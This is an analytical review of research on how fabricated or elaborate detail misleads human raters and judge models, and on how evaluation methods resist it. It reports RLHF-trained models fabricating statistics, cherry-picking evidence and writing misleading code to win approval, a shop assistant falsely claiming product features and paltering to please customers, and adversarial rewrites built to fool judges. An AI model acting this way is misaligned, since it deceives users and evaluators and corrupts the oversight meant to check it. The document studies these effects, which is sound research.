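Because the outputs themselves hardly became more correct, we can work out roughly which ones received the extra approvals. Each extra approval adds an error if the output is wrong and removes one if it is correct. For programs, approval and error both rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If evaluators had only lowered their decision criterion, they would have accepted more correct programs too. The pattern suggests instead that they became worse at telling correct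 programs from wrong ones. When the reward came from similar judgments, error rose more than approval, so evaluators probably also approved fewer correct answers.

Invented detail was part of the problem in the question task. The model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but the earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing. One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, and the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. It cited statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, including a benefit of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" indicated that the answer was correct. Even if the figure were accurate, a benefit to the national economy wouldn't show that publishers gained anything.

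The trained model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Readers who rely on contradictions to catch errors, as many did in the study by Si and colleagues, would have had fewer clues.

After training, wrong programs were harder to read but could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The programs had no names or dates to make them convincing. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the amount of detail in either task, so their experiment can't show how much of the rise in errors came from fabricated evidence.

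### Objections to the experiment

Evaluators had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes. More time would probably have helped them catch more errors, but the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. Raters who work for AI companies may also have little time per task.

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models for the question task never saw the passages. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The software also cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The model therefore had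 little chance of learning to be correct and could improve its score mainly by arguing better. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general votes, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their reproduction of the original experiment. That fall therefore depended on the choice of model or the instructions as well as on the missing text.

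*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They point out that popular training software often cuts off long text. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a passage would normally let the model read it, and the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice. The critique therefore greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size. It doesn't overturn the human results, since evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues ran no new human evaluations, so it is unknown whether the 28% of answers their improved model got wrong were more convincing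 than before.

The flawed set-up also resembles one situation in which models fabricate. When a user asks for a rare fact and the chatbot can't search the web, both the chatbot and the reward model may lack the information. The experiment suggests what training might do in that case, although its two-option format didn't let the model say it didn't know.

### A later test in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a related effect when the model often had the relevant information. An assistant based on Llama-3-8b, another small model, helped customers choose products in a simulated shop. It could see some or all of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. The researchers trained the assistant with RLHF to increase the customer's immediate satisfaction, then recorded how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the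 feature the customer wanted.

| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim that the product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. After training, the ratio was only 1.4. A customer who started with a 50% estimate that the product had the feature could reasonably have raised it to 88% after hearing the claim from the untrained assistant, but only to 59% after hearing it from the trained one.

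The assistant's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggest that it hadn't become confused about the products. Instead, its statements to customers had come to depend less on the information it had. This avoids the main objection to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, at least for the products whose missing feature the assistant could see.

After RLHF, the models also made more statements that were literally true but misleading, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. The researchers call this "paltering", and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" became more common as well, so RLHF did not just make the answers more specific.

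The shop is an extreme case because customers couldn't check the features and the training rewarded only their immediate satisfaction. In two broader sets of tests, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured increased by only 4% to 10%. They also used a judge model to identify this language, a task on which human raters often disagreed.

### Taste or mistaken belief?

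Raters may have good reasons to reward detail. Advice to "fly to a nearby airport" is little help to someone planning a trip to the Italian Riviera. In the Community Alignment data, one rater chose an answer that named the airports in Genoa, Pisa and Nice, explaining that it gave "helpful and practical tips" for booking a flight. The rater praised the answer's usefulness and didn't mention its accuracy. The people who preferred the narrow estimate of United Nations membership did so despite knowing it was wrong.

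Another rater might choose the same answer because the airport codes suggest that its writer knows the region. The first rater finds the detail useful and the second takes it as evidence of truth, but their votes have the same effect on how much a reward model favors detail.

Raters may prefer specific answers because they like detail or because they take it as a sign of truth. To separate these motives, an experimenter could write four answers to each question, matched in length and tone: a specific true one, a vague true one, a specific false one and a vague false one. One group of raters would choose the answer they preferred, and another would estimate the chance that each answer was correct, much as Hosking and colleagues used separate groups to rate quality and errors. If the first group favored specific answers but the second didn't rate them as more likely to be correct, the preference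 would be a matter of taste. If the second group gave specific answers higher estimates whether or not they were true, raters would be mistaking detail for a sign of truth.

Another group of raters could be told which answers were false before choosing. Suppose 15% of them preferred the painter's false date to the correct decade, compared with 60% of raters who weren't told. That 15% would be comparable to the people who preferred the narrow United Nations estimate. The difference of 45 percentage points would depend on raters not knowing that the date was false, although some of them may never have considered whether it was true.

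The Search Arena data come closest to this design, because some of the citations have labels showing whether they support the claim. But voters didn't estimate how likely the claims were to be true, so we can't tell from their choices why they liked the citations.

The choice of remedy depends on why raters prefer detailed answers. Sources and more time should help raters who mistake detail for truth, but may not change the votes of those who want a specific answer even when it is wrong. To correct for those votes, a developer would have to record correctness separately and penalise false details in the reward.

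## Do judge models take detail for truth?

Developers often use judge models instead of human raters because the models are faster and cheaper. A judge model is trained on far more text than any rater has read, so it might detect a false author that most people would miss. But it may also have learned from human writing that people who explain themselves in detail are usually right. In 2026, several research teams tested judges by changing the text around an answer or making a false answer more elaborate.

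### The same answer with an explanation

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE from 180 questions about medical images, charts, and scenes that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of the questions correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judge models then saw each picture, question and answer, and rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The last two ratings counted as acceptance. The judges had no reference answer, but they could check each answer against the picture.

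The judges rated each answer alone and with different kinds of accompanying text. For example, one question was which country has the second-lowest GDP per capita at the end of a chart, and the answer is "Ethiopia". The plain explanation is that Pakistan's line finishes lowest and Ethiopia's is just above it. A second version uses the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering, which adds that Pakistan's line ends just above 1,000 dollars. For a third version, the model rewrote its reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The instructions set a length of 80 to 100 words in each case.

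There were also two controls. The "empty" text is a fixed paragraph about "key visual elements" that would fit any picture, and the "mismatched" text is reasoning taken from another question of the same type.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in $c$ | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
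| Model's reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 54.5% | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 25.5% | 46.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

When answers came with a plain explanation, the judges rejected 29.7% of the wrong ones, down from 42.4%. They also accepted more right answers, so their decision criterion ($c$) dropped, while their discriminability ($d'$) did not clearly change. Ideally, $c$ would not have shifted at all, because both right and wrong answers in JUPE came with explanations. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when people read explanations from the fictional assistant Theta.

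The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the extra right answers they accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change. But if the developer used these judges to grade a model that is right half the time, then at the average acceptance rates the model would score 67% with bare answers and 79% with plain explanations, though it would be no more accurate.

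The explanations also led judges to reverse confident verdicts. With a relevant explanation attached, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect when they saw them alone. With the empty text they accepted only 10%, so random variation between ratings can't account for most of the reversals.

### What the explanation has to contain

The empty text made judges slightly stricter, so confident prose alone did not impress them. Mismatched reasoning made them much stricter, although it could be very precise. The published example describes Tajikistan's line on a chart rising from about 1.0% in 2000 to roughly 1.5% by 2009. Exact figures did not help when they were unrelated to the answer. Voters in Search Arena were more forgiving of irrelevant citations, although some of those citations covered a related topic.

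Cai and colleagues adapted one of their 41 persuasion techniques, an information-dense style, from Hackenburg and colleagues' work on political persuasion. When the writer could see the picture, this style lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 14.4 points, compared with an average of 12.7 for all the techniques. It ranked third, behind threats (15.2) and evidence-based persuasion (14.9). This is weak evidence that density matters, because the lead over the average is small and the judges agreed little on which techniques worked best.

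Density also had little chance to affect the test's results, because the writer had to stay within 100 words and could not add visual details that the original reasoning did not imply. It could fit the available facts into fewer words, but it could not invent a date, a name or a measurement, as a fabricating chatbot can. JUPE therefore measures the effect of adding a relevant explanation much better than the effect of making one more specific.

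Appeals to authority weren't unusually effective either. Rewrites that used expert endorsement lowered rejection by 13.9 points, which was above the average, and those that used authority endorsement lowered it by 11.8, which was below. Three models, including the one that wrote the explanations and one of the 14 judges, rated how much rhetoric each technique contained. Those ratings did not correlate with how well the technique worked.

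A visual cue did lead judges to accept more wrong answers. In a separate test, 12 judges assessed answers to questions about objects in everyday scenes, and Cai and colleagues sometimes drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The judges accepted 27.0% of wrong answers shown alone, 42.5% with a plain explanation, and 49.7% with both the explanation and the box. They accepted about 96% of right answers with an explanation, with or without the box. The box correctly marked the object named in the answer, but it did not show that the question was about that object. Similarly, the correct page range in the invented reply about human estimates belongs to a real paper but doesn't show who wrote that paper.

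### Telling the judge to be careful

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the judge's instructions. The table gives averages for ten judges that saw persuasive rewrites.

| Instruction | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 59.8% | 77.5% |
| Explanation, standard instruction | 75.6% | 88.7% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 69.6% | 85.7% |
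| Work out your own answer first | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| The explanation may bias you | 74.7% | 88.3% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 75.8% | 88.2% |

The cautious instruction worked best, but it restored only 6.0 of the 15.8 points that judges' rejection rate for wrong answers had lost. Asking judges to work out the answer first restored 3.1. The paper reports these gains as relative increases of 25% and 13%, which seem larger because the starting rate was so low.

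Two small Gemma models account for most of the average gain from caution. Their rejection rates for wrong answers each rose by about 22 points, while the other eight judges gained only two points on average. The Gemma models also rejected right answers about 15 points more often, so they had mainly become stricter. A developer can't assume an instruction that works for one judge will work for another.

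The "solve first" result is less discouraging than it looks, because the judges had almost no room to work out an answer. Cai and colleagues told them to determine their own answer but output only a letter, and set their reasoning to the lowest level each developer allowed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a judge would perform if it wrote out a full solution before seeing the candidate answer.

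In a related test, though, six open-weight judges had to reason step by step before rating an answer, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. These judges had the explanation in their input while they reasoned, and may have followed it.

### From pictures to text

Most judge models grade text without a picture. JUPE includes a rough approximation of this, in which eleven judges also rated the answers with a blank image in place of the picture, so they had only the question, the answer and any explanation.

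| Image | Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 57.4% | 74.1% | 0.46 | −0.42 |
| Real | Plain | 74.3% | 87.2% | 0.48 | −0.89 |
| Blank | None | 40.1% | 45.7% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Blank | Plain | 62.9% | 70.4% | 0.21 | −0.43 |

In this table, $d'$ and $c$ are estimates from the average acceptance rates. A plain explanation lowered $c$ by about 0.48 when judges could see the image and by about 0.61 when the image was blank. Explanations may therefore have more influence on a judge that has nothing to check them against. The comparison is imperfect because judges had instructions to rely on the image, and a blank one may have led them to reject bare answers they would otherwise have accepted.

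The format of the answer also affects judges' ratings. JUPE normally shows the answer and the explanation in separate fields, but a chatbot runs them together. When Cai and colleagues merged them into a single response, a plain explanation raised six judges' average rating of wrong answers by 22.7 points instead of 14.1.

A text judge may already know the facts, an advantage that the blank-image test leaves out. It can recognise a false author from memory, but it can't tell what an unseen chart shows, however much it reads. JUPE also doesn't show whether fabricated names, dates and references would influence a judge more than an ordinary explanation does.

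### Choosing between two answers

Many judges compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. A general readiness to believe does much less harm in this format. Suppose the judge's evidence for the two answers is $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an explanation adds the same amount $b$ to each. The judge picks the first answer if

$$x_1 + b > x_2 + b$$

and $b$ cancels out. If only the wrong answer has an explanation, $b$ doesn't cancel, and the chance of choosing correctly becomes

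$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d' - b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. The average acceptance rates of the 14 judges for bare answers correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.54. A judge at that level would choose correctly about 65% of the time if both answers or neither had an explanation. If only the wrong answer had one, and it added 0.39 (the average shift in JUPE), the judge would be right about 54% of the time. If only the right answer had one, the figure would rise to about 74%.

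This helps to explain why judges did so well in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, a study by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). The study used questions from public tests in medicine, law, science and other fields. GPT-4o prepared a correct answer of a few sentences for most of them and wrote a flawed version with one planted error. In a quarter of the 2,092 pairs, the error was a fabricated fact, such as an invented mechanism, statistic or reference. In the rest, it was reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, compared each pair in both orders and chose the better answer.

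Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of error. The weaker judges had the most trouble with fabricated facts. With the answers in their original order, fabricated facts fooled at least one judge in 152 of 523 pairs (29%), while each of the other three kinds of error did so in only 16 to 39 pairs (3% to 7%).

| Judge | Fabrications, full set | Fabrications, harder set | Right with and without padding | Omissions, full set |
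|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 27% | 51% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 42% | 62% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 56% | 64% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 67% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 86% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 81% | 93% | 86% |

The harder set in the third column comes closest to testing accurate detail around a false claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro added one or two true statements to each flawed answer, leaving the planted error in place, and added a minor fault to each correct answer. Every judge did worse on fabrications, and the two GPT-4o models chose the false answer more often than the correct one. The column covers only 39 pairs, and because the two changes were made together, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop.

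Li and colleagues also collected the 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. All seven judges scored lower on the fabrications in this set than on those in the full set, and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in only 12.5% of these pairs. Five of the judges still did better on these fabrications than on those in the first hard set. The set is useful for comparing judges, but the scores are low partly because the pairs were chosen from these same judges' errors.

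For the padding test, GPT-4o expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length without removing the error, and left the correct answer unchanged. A judge passed on a pair only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the padding. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on about 91% of the unpadded pairs but passed on only 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score hardly changed. Padding mostly restates or elaborates, so the test shows a bias toward longer answers, not necessarily toward answers with exact details.

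The last two columns of the table rank the judges in nearly opposite orders. The three judges that padding misled most were among the best at spotting a missing qualification, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misled least by padding but was worst at spotting omissions. A simple preference for the fuller answer would produce this pattern, because it would help a judge when the flawed answer leaves something out and mislead it when the flawed answer has extra material. With only seven judges, this explanation is tentative, and Li and colleagues didn't test it.

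The high scores on the full set also depend on which model wrote the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than GPT-4o planted the errors in 200 of the questions, every judge scored 22 to 40 points lower at spotting fabricated facts. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle, so a model's estimate of how hard an error is to spot can be badly wrong. A judge that is over 90% accurate on one model's fabrications may therefore do much worse on another's.

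The judge in this study always had a correct answer beside the false one, so it could compare the two and use any difference in their figures as a sign that one was wrong. A judge that sees a single answer has no such sign, and neither does a user reading a chatbot's reply.

### A search for weaknesses

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, had models search for the features that mislead a judge. They contrast their method with CALM, a 2024 framework that measures biases researchers had already named.

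The search begins with a short list of known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases, while trying to keep it wrong. The judge under test then chooses between the two answers and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it has to defend its reasoning further, and the teacher names any new bias it finds in that defence. The teacher then tests the new bias on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a set in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct. It rewrites every wrong answer to appeal to the new bias, and the bias is added to the list if the judge's error rate increases. The cycle runs up to four times.

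The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open-weight judges. The rewrites raised error rates by 6.9 points on average. The largest increase was in mathematics (11.1 points), where the judges had originally made the fewest mistakes.

Several of the biases found in one judge, Qwen3-8B, concern detail. Wrong answers written to suit an "elaboration bias" raised its error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, and those written to suit an "explanation bias" raised it to 45.1%. A "numerical bias" had a smaller effect, raising the error rate from 37.1% to 41.3%, and from 40.2% to 45.5% on general knowledge questions. In runs with other starting lists, the search also produced a "completeness bias", a "richness bias" and a "content bias", all preferences for more detailed or comprehensive answers. A model named these biases based on another model's justifications of errors, so the names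 are better treated as overlapping descriptions than as separate mechanisms.

Very little evidence was also needed to confirm a bias. "Moral licensing" was confirmed because it raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. The judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by about as much from one round to the next. The numerical effect is ten times larger, but it is still only about 26 extra mistakes by one small model.

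Length is a more serious problem, but Lai and colleagues argue that it was not the main cause of the extra errors. They tested this on a second dataset by cutting the rewritten answers to their original length.

| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten answers | Rewritten, then shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.9% errors | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% errors | 54.7% | 36.1% |

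Cutting off the end of each answer removed about 90% of the increase. The cut would also have removed some of the persuasive material, and it may have made the answers look unfinished, so the effect of length alone is hard to measure. But these figures are more consistent with a large effect of length than with the paper's conclusion.

The rewrites always made the wrong answer more elaborate. Like the padding test, they can show that a judge prefers elaborate answers, but not that it has become worse at telling true answers from false ones. The same preference would help the judge choose correctly if the correct answer were more elaborate.

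Lai and colleagues then built JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 pairs whose rewritten wrong answers are on average only 8.4% longer than the originals. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, up from 36.7% in the original JudgeBench. Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most resistant of the five models tested, chose it in 20.4%, up from 11.9%. The set contains only pairs that had fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, whichever answer came first, so these error rates show how badly judges can do on selected examples rather than how they do on average.

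The same rewriting can produce training data. Lai and colleagues trained two judge models on preference data whose losing answers had been rewritten to be more tempting. Mistral-7B's error rate fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the original preference data raised their error rates to 20.6% and 23.2%. The improvement is small, but the harm from the original data is further evidence that human and model preferences are an imperfect guide to correctness.

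### Claims a judge has never heard of

A judge can't check a claim from memory if it has never read about the person involved. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) created this situation with claims about invented people, some true and some false within an invented world. The judges saw each claim alone or with short news reports that repeated it, and answered "true" or "false". The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

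| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three invented outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

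Without a report, the judges accepted almost none of the claims. With reports, they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, so $d'$ was close to zero. No judge could have done better, because nothing in the prompts distinguished true claims from false ones. The experiment can only show how much it takes for a judge to accept a claim, and whether the judge mistakes other things for evidence.

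A single report is some evidence if news is usually accurate, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been reasonable to believe it. Two more copies of the same text add almost no evidence, yet they raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 90%. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the claims when the copies carried the names of three outlets and none when they carried the name of one. An outlet's name is a surrounding detail that is easy to invent, and here varying it was enough to make copies of one report pass for separate sources.

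Copies attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News were no more convincing than those attributed to invented outlets, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer of them. This agrees with JUPE, in which appeals to authority worked about as well as other techniques. A fabricated journal reference might still convince a judge model, because a reference suggests that somebody has examined the evidence, while a news agency's name shows only where a report came from.

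Allowing the judges to answer "unsure" made Gemini 2.5 Pro more careful with a single report, after which it accepted only 11% of the false claims and was unsure about the rest. It still accepted 59% after three copies of the report and 100% after three differently worded reports. The option did not make phi4 more careful. It accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies.

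Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies automatically, so that the judge would see only one report from each source. One of their detectors treats a report as a rewrite if few of its names are new compared with an earlier report on the same subject. In a test on real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims without filtering. With filtering, it accepted 9% when the copies were plain and 14% when they were rewrites, but 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. Invented names presumably made those rewrites look like independent reporting, so fabricated detail can cause errors in a simple program as well as in a judge model.

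### When the judge knows better

Prior knowledge makes a judge harder to mislead. Metales and colleagues found that three copies led phi4 to accept 24% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts, compared with 90% of false claims about invented people. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16% and 76%.

But the judges were about as reluctant to accept true updates to known facts. With three copies, phi4 accepted 20% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%. The judges were rejecting claims that conflicted with their memory, whether or not the claims were true. This protects a judge against fabrications about settled matters, such as who wrote a paper in 1995, but it would make the judge worse at assessing an answer about last week's news.

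JUPE has a similar test with 70 easy picture questions. The judges answered 93% of these correctly on their own. Cai and colleagues then showed them deliberately wrong answers, and the judges accepted 16% of the answers that had no explanation and about 23% of those with a persuasive one. This rise of six or seven points is about half the rise on the main set. Because the test used only wrong answers, it can't separate a change in $d'$ from a change in $c$.

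Knowledge therefore helps only if the judge uses it. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, models that could identify an impossible statistic when reviewing it alone often failed to do so in a longer discussion. Some of JUPE's judges likewise accepted an answer they would not have given themselves. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all the easy questions correctly, but persuasive explanations still lowered its rejection rate for wrong answers by about six points.

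### Which judges are misled, and by what

The effect of explanations varies widely between judge models. In JUPE, adding an explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which judges rejected it by about 20 points on average for the eight open-weight judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation.

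These two models resisted explanations for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter when given any text, even the empty paragraph, so the content of the explanation hardly affected it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted 61.5% of the wrong answers that had a plain explanation, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted without one. On the questions about everyday scenes, explanations did increase the share of wrong answers GPT-5.6 Luna accepted, but only by about four points. A judge's resistance to explanations is therefore separate from its skill, and a developer has to measure both.

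A judge's rank also changes with the type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of its group at spotting fabricated facts and the worst at spotting missing qualifications. Li and colleagues also tested their seven judges on JudgeBench-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 11 points lower there than on JudgeBench. Claude Haiku 4.5's was 47 points lower, though it had been nearly the best at catching fabrications in the ordinary pairs.

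Judge models responded most clearly to details that appeared to support the answer, such as a relevant explanation, a box around the named object or a second outlet with the same story. Longer answers also misled many of them. Precise figures about something else counted against an answer, and famous names had little effect. The evidence on exactness itself is limited because the numerical rewrites had a modest effect on one small judge and the information-dense style could not add new facts. In the rewriting experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, judge models even chose vague answers more often than people did.

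None of these experiments had judges choose between a false exact answer, such as "14 March 1962", and a true vague one, such as "the early 1960s", though this choice matters most for fabricated detail. The experiment that would separate taste from mistaken belief in human raters, using exact and vague answers that are either true or false, would also suit judge models. Including both famous and obscure people would show how much the result depends on the judge's prior knowledge. One item could pair the invented reply with a version that keeps its false authors but omits the volume, issue and page numbers.

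## Which ways of evaluating resist convincing detail?

Many judge models are more likely to accept an answer that comes with a relevant explanation, and telling them to be cautious only partly corrects this. Convincing detail has less influence on methods that rely less on an overall impression. An evaluator can split the answer into claims, compare it with a known answer, look up its sources, question the answering model again or measure that model's internal activity. Each of these methods still misses some false answers.

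### Checking one claim at a time

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to measure how much of a long text is accurate. A model splits the text into atomic claims, and a checker compares each one with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, write this as

$$\text{FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

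where $A_y$ is the list of claims in the text $y$, $C$ is the source, and each supported claim counts as 1.

The checker, a person or another model, judges each claim without seeing the rest of the answer, so a persuasive explanation elsewhere in the text can't influence the judgment. In the simplest automatic version, a model reads only the claim and the words "True or False?", so it has to rely on memory. In a better version, software first retrieves Wikipedia passages for the model to read.

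Surrounding detail can still raise the score, because every accurate detail counts as much as the central claim. Suppose a chatbot gives a longer version of the invented reply about human estimates. It still wrongly names Tversky and Kahneman as the authors, but it gets the title, journal, volume, issue, year, pages, number of studies, field and main topic right. Nine of the ten claims are true, so the reply scores 90% although it answers the user's question wrongly. If the software counts each author's name as a separate claim, the score is 82%.

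Giving more weight to the central claim changes the result. The table shows four ways to score the reply and what happens to each score if the chatbot adds ten more true details.

| Scoring rule | Nine true details | Nineteen true details |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts equally | 90% | 95% |
| The central claim counts nine times as much as a detail | 50% | 68% |
| The central claim is worth half the score | 50% | 50% |
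| The score is zero if the central claim is false | 0% | 0% |

Only the last two rules prevent the extra details from raising the score. Both require someone to decide which claim is central. That is easy when the user has asked a specific question, but harder for a biography or a summary.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found a similar weakness in several programs that rate how well a summary agrees with its source. They added a random accurate sentence from the source to summaries that contained an error. Four of the six programs raised their scores disproportionately, often by as much as they did when a person corrected the error. Adding sentences with no content also raised the scores of several programs. GPT-4o-mini, which rated the whole summary, was the least affected by these additions.

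### When every part is true

Chiang and Lee show that a text can also pass claim-by-claim checking and still be false if it mixes facts about two people with the same name. A small Llama model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gave his year of birth as 1936, which is true of a swimmer, and his year of death as 1970, which is true of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every claim about one man or the other, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though the person it describes never existed.

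Chiang and Lee tested how often this happens with 500 names, shared on Wikipedia by an average of 4.6 people each. They gave models five passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. Their alternative score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, matches each group to one Wikipedia page, and checks its claims against only that page. One biography of the historian John Hemming, which included the schooling of two namesakes, received 100% under the original score and 71% under D-FActScore.

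The table gives average scores for 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore, human checkers | D-FActScore, human checkers | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages but worse at keeping facts about different people separate. The automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the models correctly, but it misses many cases where the text mixes people up, and it scores Llama eight points too high. These models are several years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the flaw in FActScore's formula affects text from any model.

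A misleading order of events can also make a false story out of true statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model retold the story as if they had happened in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the altered version, Amy goes out with John first, which seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

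The altered stories put events in the wrong order, but this error disappears when an evaluator splits the text into separate claims. Zheng and colleagues measured how often an evaluator would score a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen altered one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | Accurate summary scored higher |
|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% |
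| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% |

DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as a character's job, and computes

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events, $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and $S_{EO}$ is the share of event pairs in the right order. If the altered story puts the outing first, then the violence, then the separation, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order. $S_{EO}$ is then 1/3, and a story with no other content scores 33%. If the writer adds seven true descriptions of the characters, $\alpha$ falls to 0.3 and the score rises to 80%, so accurate detail dilutes this error too.

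Zheng and colleagues emphasise that DoveScore beats FActScore by 14.8 points, but it beats GPT-4o-mini given the whole summary by only one point. On the subtlest alterations, it does slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini (57.9% versus 58.6%). Most of its gain over FActScore comes from restoring information that FActScore discards. The study tested GPT-4o-mini and open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, so stronger models may detect more of the altered stories.

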